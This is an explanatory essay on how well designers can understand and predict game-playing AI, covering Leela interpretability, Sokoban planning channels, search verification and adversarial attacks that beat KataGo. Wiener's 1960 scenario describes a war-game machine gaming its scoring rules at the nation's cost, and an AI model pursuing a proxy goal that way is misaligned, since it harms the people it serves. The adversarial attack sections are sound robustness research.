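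3. They run the original position again, but at one layer they replace the activations for one square with the saved ones. The later layers then carry on as usual.
4. They measure how far the log odds of the knight move, ln(p / (1 − p)), have fallen.

If the knight move becomes much less likely, the network was relying on information stored on that square at that layer. Jenner and colleagues repeated this for every square and layer in about 22,500 puzzles. They count each side's moves separately, so the third move in the example is the rook's. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the corrupted one and the one where the first move lands, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would turn 50% into about 37%. We would not expect a network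 that evaluated only the current position to depend so heavily on a square where nothing happens for two more moves.

The researchers also found one route by which this information travels. Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and its attention heads pass information between squares. Each head uses a 64 × 64 grid of numbers to set how much passes from each square to each other square. In one head of layer 12, Jenner and colleagues zeroed the one number that controls the flow from the third move's square to the first move's square. This lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect. A probe could also predict the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

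The puzzles made look-ahead easier to find, because Jenner and colleagues kept only those that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though they were faint by then. Where two lines were about equally good, he found evidence that the network took both into account. But the attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered much less in other types of puzzle, and in some types no single head mattered much. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

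Patching shows that the network's output depended on information stored in a certain place, at least for that position and that corruption. It doesn't show what the information was or how later layers used it. It can also miss information stored in several places, because overwriting one copy changes little. Mixing two runs may produce activations that no real position would, and the network's response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

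### Forgotten checkmates

Sandmann and colleagues examined the same Leela network layer by layer. They passed each layer's activations directly to the final stage that chooses a move, skipping the layers in between, to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output.

Researchers collected 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles, nearly half of which end in checkmate. When they repeated the patching and probing experiments on these puzzles, the results looked much like those from puzzles that Leela solves, with somewhat smaller effects. So the look-ahead was working, but the network still played the wrong move. In 68.3% of cases, it played a quiet move, with no check or capture. Its value estimate still favoured the right move in 97% of cases.

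To find out why, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8's hand-written terms to measure what kinds of moves each layer preferred. Late layers shifted towards moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats. When the researchers changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. This is good evidence that a preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead, though the researchers don't know how the network implements this preference. The complete Leela engine is less affected because it usually finds these moves if it has enough time to search.

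### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player must push every box in a warehouse onto a marked square. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers had trained a network to play by reinforcement learning, with no search and no model of the rules, and it behaved as if it planned. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that such a network contained a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to find plans in a network of the same type and changed those plans to steer its actions.

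Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found that they could read the plan without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the level. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand. In some, a high number on a square means the network will push a box from that square in a particular direction.

| What the channel holds | Channels |
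|---|---|
| Planned box moves in one direction | 20 |
| Planned player moves in one direction | 10 |
| Planned moves in several directions | 29 |
| The next action | 8 |
| Locations of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No label found | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three rows make up the plan. When the researchers erased what these channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 plan channels picked at random still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers also rewrote the plan to make the network take a different action from the one it was about to. This worked 86.3% of the time with the channels for box moves and 53.2% with those for player moves, which matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

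Because the plan was visible, Taufeeque and colleagues could also work out from the weights how the network builds it. Some weights extend a path forwards from a box, one square at a time, and others extend one backwards from a target. Negative numbers at walls and other obstacles spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path replace it. The network had trained only on levels of 10 × 10 squares, but the researchers got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. They found similar channels and weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

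### Looking for concepts without a label

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has thought of. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, wanted ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each position they took the line that AlphaZero's search preferred and some lines that it rejected, and computed the vector v with the smallest possible weights for which

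v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step along the way. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the preferred and rejected lines, and the dot stands for a weighted sum, as in a probe. The vector therefore measures something that the better line has more of, even if nobody knows what it is. For lines that seemed to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

The team discarded 97.6% of the vectors because a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn the concepts from examples, and then 27.1% of the rest because they fitted human games as well as AlphaZero's. The researchers taught some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters by showing them puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. On new puzzles for the same concepts, the grandmasters' scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%.

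In one puzzle, AlphaZero plays a bishop move that provokes Black into advancing a pawn. This leaves a weakness near Black's king that makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster who studied the concept behind the bishop move solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards. But each player saw at most 48 puzzles in total, and no comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or luck. The researchers could also describe the concepts only loosely. They described this one as a combination of placing one's own pieces better, restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses.

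Newer methods produce many unlabelled concepts at once. Lin and colleagues trained replacements for the layers of a stronger Leela network. Each replacement uses thousands of simple units, called features, to imitate a layer, and only a few features are active on any one square. A person can look at the positions that activate a feature most and guess what it detects. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each unit responded to the same thing. Features averaged 4.15 in one type of layer and 3.73 in the other, while the network's original neurons averaged 2.05. *Chessformer* (2026) applied a similar method to Maia-3, a network that imitates human players, and found features for forks and pins that were most active on the squares involved.

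Lin and colleagues checked the labels against written rules, and some fit badly. A feature for the player's own pawns matched its rule perfectly, but another seemed to detect squares where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate, and its match was poor. The rule held only 67% of the time when this feature was active, and the feature was active in 10% of the cases where the rule held. They suspect that the network divides such concepts more finely than their rules do.

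The researchers then used the features to study a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. One feature marks squares defended by an enemy rook, and it was correctly inactive on h7. When the researchers activated it there, the probability of the checkmating move fell to 9.3%, as would be expected if the network was now treating the h7 pawn as defended by the rook.

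They also found that the network underrated the checkmate partly because of White's pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with it. Switching off the feature that detected the pawn raised the checkmate's probability by 62 points, to 90.6%, about as much as taking the pawn off the board. Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn made the network overrate White's need to defend, and they name two other features that pass this effect on. But changing those two features directly shifted the move probabilities by only two to four percentage points, so most of the jump is still unexplained.

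### Compared with the old printout

The named rows of Stockfish's classical table accounted for the entire score. No learned player has a comparable breakdown. The probe that reached an r² of 0.75 left a quarter of the variation unexplained, and it was predicting Stockfish's score instead of AlphaZero's. In the Sokoban network, researchers named 75 of the 96 channels, but a named channel may also do other things, and the 21 unnamed channels may matter in situations nobody has tested.

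The old rows were also causes of the score by construction, so a developer who doubled the weight for king safety could calculate the effect on any position in advance. Probing can't assure researchers that what it finds is a cause. Patching and related methods do identify causes, but researchers have to run the network to measure the size of each effect, and the effects aren't additive. In Lin and colleagues' example, zeroing the links that carried information from White's bishop to h7 in three features lowered the checkmate from 28.8% to 23.4%. A stronger push against the same three features lowered it to 0.7%. The researchers attribute this to other features that do a similar job elsewhere in the network.

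The old table was complete because the formula contained only terms that people had written. For a network, a list of those terms can leave a serious gap, because someone who probed only for them would never learn of a habit they don't describe. Methods that start without labels can find such habits, as with the pawn on g2, though a person still has to notice the odd feature among thousands and work out what it does.

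Work on Sokoban gives reason for hope about inspecting learned players. Researchers located the plan inside a network that plays the game, rewrote it, explained how the weights produce it, and used that explanation to make the network solve a level far larger than any it had trained on. An explanation that allows such specific changes is close to what a programmer knows about hand-written code. The explanation also held for networks from other training runs.

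Leela's forgotten checkmates are the best evidence on the other side. Jenner and colleagues had identified a real mechanism that measurably influenced Leela's choice of move. Yet someone who relied on it to predict Leela's moves would have been wrong in thousands of puzzles, because another part of the network overrode it. The original experiments could not have revealed this because they used only puzzles that Leela solved.

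A mechanism may also shift when conditions change. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input and uses the same weights to imitate players at every rating. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) switched off each of the model's 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered were deeper in the network. For knight forks, their average position moved 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network. A map of the important heads at one rating would therefore be partly inaccurate at another.

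The sceptical reading fits the chess evidence better. Sokoban has few kinds of objects and a goal that breaks down into paths on a grid, and the Sokoban network's channels happen to match that grid. Chess networks have to weigh many considerations against each other. Researchers have so far explained individual mechanisms much better than how the network resolves conflicts between them, and the second is more important for predicting its next move.

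## What could designers of hand-coded players predict?

Builders of hand-coded programs could seldom predict the programs' moves, and researchers cannot yet predict a chess network's moves by studying its mechanisms. Deep Blue's programmers knew how it chose moves, but they had to run it to find out what it would play against Kasparov. They could still predict that it would beat almost any human opponent and that it would never move a bishop like a knight. Predicting a program's next move, the result of a game and what the program will never do each requires different knowledge, so designers can lose the ability to make one kind of prediction and keep the others.

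### Why a stronger program's moves are hard to foresee

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains why Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting its moves. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. The term is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. When he tried to write about a superhuman intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that nobody could write it.

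The entry then shows that someone who can't predict a player's moves can still be confident about the result. Suppose a spectator gives each of Deep Blue's possible moves a probability, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The spectator's predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but the spectator should bet on Deep Blue to win and on RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue plays a move that the spectator thought unlikely, it has probably found something the spectator missed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

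Deep Blue's programmers were confident in the result because they knew that it searched for positions that were good for it, and searched well. Such confidence is justified only as far as the program does search well, and players have since found ways to beat Go programs that are far stronger than any human.

Limits on what a program can do are easier to establish. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice facing the best chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The program can only output chess moves. A learned player with the same output has the same limit, so switching to neural networks doesn't remove it.

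Designers lost the ability to predict moves because programs came to play better than they did, not because the programs used neural networks. The argument about Deep Blue depends on its strength, so it applies to any program that plays better than its designers, except in games as simple as tic-tac-toe, where people already know the best play.

### Wiener and Samuel

Samuel had the first version of his checkers program running in 1952 and the version that learned in 1954, according to Cordeschi's *AI Turns Fifty* (2007). *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Scientist, recounts that the program began beating him quite early on.

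In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener took IBM's checkers machines as a warning. He entirely rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. A machine with fixed weights for material and mobility seems rigid to its opponents, he wrote, but a learning machine reviews past games to find the weights that would have best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. People had still chosen the factors it considered, but its tactics and even its weights could surprise them. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

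He worried mainly that a machine might finish its task before people understood what it was doing, even if they could eventually understand any machine they built, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver can brake. He imagined a machine that had learned to fight from war games. If the rules for winning those games differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

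Samuel replied in the same journal that September. In the passages collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he defends the belief that Wiener had attacked. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

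Both can be right, because Samuel was writing about where a program's behaviour comes from and Wiener about whether anyone can foresee it. The rules of chess determine the best move in a position, but people may still take centuries to find it. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls being taught as a student that deterministic machines could never do anything new, and then seeing game programs do things that nobody appeared to have programmed.

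If behaviour follows from written rules, as Samuel held, a designer can trace it back to them afterwards. Wiener objected that afterwards may be too late, which matters a great deal in war but hardly at all in checkers. His own article also describes a weakness that someone who knew the design could have predicted, even without predicting any particular move. The checkers machines were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. Wiener attributed this to their using the same strategy at every stage, although moving into position matters more than direct attack once few pieces are left.

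### What the code guaranteed

A search program builds its tree from legal moves, so it always chooses a legal move if the code that lists them is correct. Programmers can check that code by counting the move sequences it generates. From the starting position, chess has 20 possible first moves, 400 sequences of two moves, 8,902 of three and 197,281 of four, so a program that gets a different total has a bug.

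A plain minimax search also guarantees its score to a known depth. If it looks four moves ahead and returns +1, White can reach a position that the evaluation function scores at +1 or better, whatever Black replies. Alpha-beta pruning keeps this guarantee because it only skips moves that cannot change the result. Strong chess engines weaken it when they also skip moves that merely look bad, or search them less deeply. Monte Carlo tree search weakens it further by deliberately leaving moves out. Plaat explains that researchers accustomed to minimax insisted on trying every move, because a move that looks harmless can begin a deep attack. Yet Monte Carlo tree search worked much better in Go when it appeared in 2006, well before neural networks made it famous.

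The third guarantee was reproducible runs, though as with Stockfish this required a fixed search depth and a single processor thread. Parallel threads usually share a table of results, and small differences in timing decide whether one thread stores a result before another looks for it. The second thread may therefore cut off a branch on one run and search it on the next. A time limit can also make runs differ, because the program may search deeper when the computer is less busy.

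Designers could guarantee perfect play where they had worked a game out completely. To build an endgame table, a program lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks each checkmate as lost for the side that is checkmated. It then works backwards from these positions. A position is won for the side to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The program repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. Tables now cover chess positions with up to seven pieces, except those where castling is still possible. The longest win with seven pieces takes more than 500 moves to reach checkmate against the best defence. The table guarantees the result at every step but contains no reasons for the moves.

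Samuel's success with checkers created the false impression that the game was solved, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at that university proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They combined a search from the opening position with a table of all 39 trillion positions that have ten pieces or fewer. A program that follows their proof from the opening position cannot lose to any opponent.

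### Proving a search correct

Most game programs are too complicated for their designers to be sure the search does what they intended. In *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025) therefore wrote more than 15 versions of minimax search in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Programmers state the conditions that must hold before and after each procedure and on every pass through a loop, and Dafny tries to prove that they always do.

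The hardest versions use a transposition table, which stores the result for each position so that the program doesn't have to search it again when a different order of moves leads there. Each entry holds a score, the depth of the search that produced it, and a flag that marks the score as exact, a lower bound or an upper bound. Bounds are common because alpha-beta pruning often stops as soon as it has established that a position is good enough or bad enough.

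The correct answer is hard to define when a search reuses stored results. A search that needs to look two moves beyond a position may find a stored result from a search that looked four moves beyond it. Using that result is sensible, but the final score then mixes depths and may not be the minimax value at any single depth.

Wesselink and colleagues call a score correct if some tree justifies it. This tree, the witness, has to meet four conditions:

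1. It is part of the full game tree.
2. It contains every position down to the required depth.
3. Below that depth, it includes either all the moves from a position or none of them. Otherwise it could omit the opponent's best reply and make a bad move look good.
4. The score agrees with the witness's own minimax value.

The fourth condition has to allow for bounds. At each point, the search knows a range, from α to β, within which the exact score still matters. If e is the witness's minimax value, the search may return x when

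e ≤ x ≤ α, or α < x = e < β, or β ≤ x ≤ e

Inside the range the score must be exact. Outside it, the score only has to be a bound on the correct side.

The researchers proved that a version published on Wikipedia always meets these conditions. The proof takes about 850 lines, and Dafny checks it in around four seconds. Real programs constantly overwrite old entries, so the proof allows the table's contents to change at any moment, as long as every entry has its own witness. As far as the researchers know, this was the first such proof for a search that combines a depth limit, alpha-beta pruning and a transposition table. Earlier work had verified a search with a table, but only one that always searched to the end of the game.

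They could not prove the same of an algorithm that the computer scientist Tony Marsland published in 1986. The step where the proof failed led them to a counterexample. In it, White has two moves, and the program must look two moves ahead with a range from 0 to 5. White's first move is worth at most 0. The second allows two replies, scored 2 and 1, so it is worth 1, which is the right answer at this depth. A search of the whole tree would give 4.

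The table holds an entry from an earlier, deeper search, which found that the position is worth at least 3. Marsland's algorithm uses this to raise the bottom of the range from 0 to 3. When it reaches the reply scored 2, it stops examining White's second move, which can no longer reach 3, and never looks at the reply scored 1. It returns 2, which no witness can justify. The Wikipedia version uses a stored bound only if it can then return immediately. Here that would require a bound of at least 5, so it ignores the entry, searches normally and returns 1.

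The researchers also found a complete search that starts from an empty table, stores the entry itself, and later triggers the fault when it uses that entry, so the fault can occur without anyone planting the entry. They don't conclude that Marsland's algorithm is wrong in practice, and they leave open whether it would meet another definition of correctness. Anyone could read the algorithm, which is about 20 lines long and had been in print for almost four decades, but it took a failed proof to reveal this behaviour.

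Even the successful proof covers only the search. It allows the evaluation function's scores to be any whole numbers, so it would also hold for a program whose scores were meaningless and that lost every game.

### The horizon effect

Some failures occurred even though the search worked as intended. UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a set of course notes, describes a program that looks seven moves ahead and has a trapped knight. By giving up a pawn elsewhere, it can delay the knight's capture until after the last move it examines. The search then counts only the loss of the pawn, so the program gives up the pawn and later loses the knight as well.

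A smaller tree shows how this happens. Suppose White cannot save a knight that Black is about to take. White can make a quiet move or push a pawn to attack Black's queen. Black's best reply to the pawn push is to take the pawn. The scores count only material, with 3 for a knight and 1 for a pawn.

```
White to move
├── quiet move
│   └── Black takes the knight                      −3
│       └── White moves, Black moves                −3
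└── pawn attacks the queen
    └── Black takes the pawn                        −1
        └── White moves, Black takes the knight     −4
```

A program that looks two moves ahead compares −3 with −1 and gives up the pawn. If it looked four moves ahead, it would compare −3 with −4 and make the quiet move. Following captures to the end, as Shannon proposed, doesn't help, because White has nothing to capture after Black takes the pawn, so the score stays at −1.

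Searching deeper only postpones the problem. If White has a second pawn to throw away, the four-move search scores that line −2 and makes the same mistake, losing two pawns instead of one. Chess Programming Wiki's *Horizon Effect* quotes an example from Marsland in which Black's queen is lost. A program searching eight moves ahead puts one pawn after another in the way of White's bishop and scores the line as if giving up four pawns had saved the queen.

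Programmers knew several ways to reduce the damage from the horizon effect. The 1960s program Mac Hack VI usually looked six moves ahead, but went further if pieces were still under attack. Robert Hyatt (2006), a veteran chess programmer, wrote in the forum post *Re: What is horizon effect?* that checks are among the most common delaying moves, because the opponent has to answer them. Many programs therefore search one move deeper after every check, so that a series of checks cannot use up the available depth. But Hyatt thought the effect could not be eliminated, and Marsland wrote that all programs exhibit it. In 1998, Hyatt suggested that the only answer was a faster program. Amir Ban, another chess programmer, objected that reducing a program's exposure to the horizon effect should come first, because that exposure usually limits its strength more than search depth does.

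Designers knew what caused this failure and could predict that a program would give away material to put off a loss, but they could not list the positions in which this would happen. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, attributes the "unpredictable evaluation errors" to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for stopping the search. A programmer could fully understand each of these and still be surprised by their combined effect.

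### Emergent behaviour in video games

Interactions of this kind are more common in video games, where a character's behaviour also depends on the player, the level and other characters. In the earlier utility-system example, a guard with health 40 scores retreating and chasing equally when the intruder is 8 metres away. If the intruder backs away to 9 metres, the guard retreats. If the intruder then follows to 7 metres, the guard chases. A player who notices this can keep the guard switching between the two for as long as they like, although neither formula specifies this behaviour.

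Real utility systems have many more formulas. A developer who used one for computer-controlled opponents in a shooting game told Jacob and colleagues that you have to know what every parameter does. The developer warned that if you change the response to one set of inputs without a matching change elsewhere, "you'll get into dangerous behaviour accidentally very quickly". Another developer, whose online game needed hundreds of different creatures instead of tens, struggled to make the system prioritise their behaviours consistently.

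On earlier projects, that developer's team had written automatic tests for behaviour, such as checking whether a character had jumped since the game started. They found such tests infeasible in the new game because it was so open-ended, and so much of its behaviour emerged from its systems acting on one another, that the designers no longer had an expected result to test against.

Behaviour trees were also less predictable than they look. One developer described a large boss monster that ended up on a map built for small creatures. Players could hide where it couldn't reach them, and the monster stood there. Its tree was still readable, but reading the tree alone could not have revealed the problem, which depended on the monster's size relative to the map. A developer working with planners had similar trouble when characters that behaved well in simple test levels were moved to finished levels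 with more physical detail.

The 17 people Jacob and colleagues interviewed described difficulties they had run into, so their accounts show that these failures occur in professional work but not how often. Some of the designers also wanted to be surprised. One struggled with a utility system until they stopped trying to make it behave like a script. Another insisted on testing characters personally, because professional testers might report unusual but welcome behaviour as a bug.

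## How do learned players fail in ways their designers did not foresee?

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than any professional. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though that program loses to human amateurs. Go players had practised with KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

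### Training an attacker

KataGo trains and searches much as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a copy of KataGo with fixed weights. They trained it only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could run that network but could not read its weights. A new attacker would have lost every game to the finished KataGo, so it started against an early version from KataGo's training history. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to later versions and then to versions that searched more.

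The first successful attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, then passed as well and won. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 of its next test games.

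They then trained an attacker against KataGo with the rule in place, and it found something much harder to block. In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring around some of the attacker's stones, and then captures the ring. In this much simplified picture, X is KataGo, O is the attacker, and dots are empty points:

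```
O O O O O O O
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O . O X .
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
O O O O O O O
```

The attacker plays at the right-hand edge, on the last empty point next to the ring, and takes all 16 stones. In a real game, losing them usually decides the result. Human players would avoid the mistakes that lead to the capture, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The researchers call this strategy the cyclic attack.

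More search only partly protects KataGo from the attack. With 4,096 simulations a move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker still won 97.3% of 1,000 games. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million simulations a move, and 72% of 50 when it used ten million, which takes over an hour a move even on high-end home hardware. The attacker used 600. KataGo's search uses the same network to score the positions it reaches, so the network's misjudgement carries over until the search goes deep enough to reach the capture.

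Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually anyone. The weakness extends beyond one set of weights, since other players have used the attack on several other top Go programs. The trained attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had not trained against either program and its search was still predicting KataGo's replies.

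### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 simulations. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 simulations, still by capturing rings.

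Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had trained on such positions for longer, and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a new program with a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might produce a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers then trained attackers against each defended program.

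| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker of the series | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
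| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because Go forbids a move that repeats an earlier board position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even has an input that marks the forbidden moves.

Nine rounds of training against attackers gave KataGo partial protection. With enough search, each new version beat the attacker it had trained against more than 95% of the time, and it also beat the earlier attackers. But a separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the final defender's training compute to win most games against it at 512 simulations. This attacker won by forming a long, stretched ring, while the last attacker of the series tended to form a ring around a very small group. People find these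 variants about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defence against one did not reliably work against another.

The original attacker had never played the transformer program, but it won 2.5% of their games when the program used 512 simulations. Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only equally strong copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its misjudgement of rings. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

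Their newest KataGo network dates from May 2024, and it is not known whether current networks would withstand a newly trained attacker. Only a new attack could settle this, since each of these defences did well against the attackers it had already faced. The compute required is an obstacle, because the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders in the nine rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less compute. It trains no attacker and searches for varied situations in which a policy does badly.

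### Leela against exact answers

An attacker can find failures but can't measure how common they are across all positions. Endgame tables make this measurement possible for the positions they cover. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela Chess Zero on every three- and four-piece ending position where a wrong move could change the result. It counted a mistake whenever Leela's move turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

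In the 20.6 million positions with four pieces, a strong Leela network made 47,581 mistakes, or about one in 430 positions, when it chose moves without search. With 400 simulations per move, it made 714, or about one in 29,000. In positions with three pieces, it made no mistakes with the same amount of search.

The network did worst on rare kinds of positions. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the tested positions are draws. Without search, the network made mistakes in 2% of these draws but in only 0.15% of the won positions. Search corrected most mistakes but occasionally introduced one. In one position, the network preferred a winning pawn move, but when Leela searched up to 1,600 simulations, it switched to a king move that only draws. From 2,700 simulations onward, it settled on the winning move.

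Leela can also miss a forced checkmate with far more pieces on the board. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) gives an example from a game against Stockfish 12 in which White can force checkmate in five moves. Leela's network rated a different rook move more highly, and Leela had not found the checkmate after searching more than a million positions. An ordinary alpha-beta search would find it almost at once. In a puzzle from *Chess AI* (2021), Leela searched 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate. It devoted 92.5% of that search to a single capture, partly because its network had rated that capture highly.

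Nobody knows the correct score for most chess positions, but a tester can still find pairs of positions that should have the same score. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for pairs that Leela scored differently in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). Leela used 400 simulations and scored positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

| Change that should not affect the score | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
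|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's own recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If a chess engine's estimates before and after its own recommended move disagree, at least one is wrong, even if no human can say which. In a position from a master-level game, the engine Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black made that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move allows White to force checkmate.

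Eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions with the largest disagreements to make new ones. At 1,600 simulations, it found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. The percentages in the table therefore describe typical positions, and could badly understate how often an opponent who looks for failures might find them.

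### A game with a one-line solution

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take as many as they like from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the heaps hold 3, 4 and 5 counters. Write the numbers in binary and put a 1 under each column that contains an odd number of 1s:

```
3     0 1 1
4     1 0 0
5     1 0 1
      -----
      0 1 0  =  2
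```

The result is called the exclusive-or of the heaps, written 3 ⊕ 4 ⊕ 5 = 2. If s is the exclusive-or of all the heaps and is not zero, the winning rule is

find a heap h for which h ⊕ s is smaller than h, and reduce it to h ⊕ s

Here 3 ⊕ 2 = 1, so taking 2 from the heap of 3 wins. It is the only winning move, since 4 ⊕ 2 = 6 and 5 ⊕ 2 = 7 would both require making a heap larger, which isn't allowed. The heaps are now 1, 4 and 5, with an exclusive-or of zero. The opponent has to change one heap, which changes at least one binary digit and makes some column odd again. The first player can then always restore zero. An empty board also has an exclusive-or of zero, so the first player takes the last counter.

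Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, with starting heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. With five heaps, its value network learned to tell won positions from lost ones with 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell to a little over 60% with six heaps and about 50% with seven, no better than guessing. The policy network's choices with seven heaps were also barely better than random.

Even with five heaps, the program had learned some positions but not similar ones. From the starting position of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the winning move is to take the whole heap of 9, and the policy network gave it a probability of 97.9%. If a player instead takes two counters from the heap of 7, the only winning reply is to take 7 from the heap of 9, but the network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking 8 from that heap. After more than four million simulations, the search had tried the winning move about nine times.

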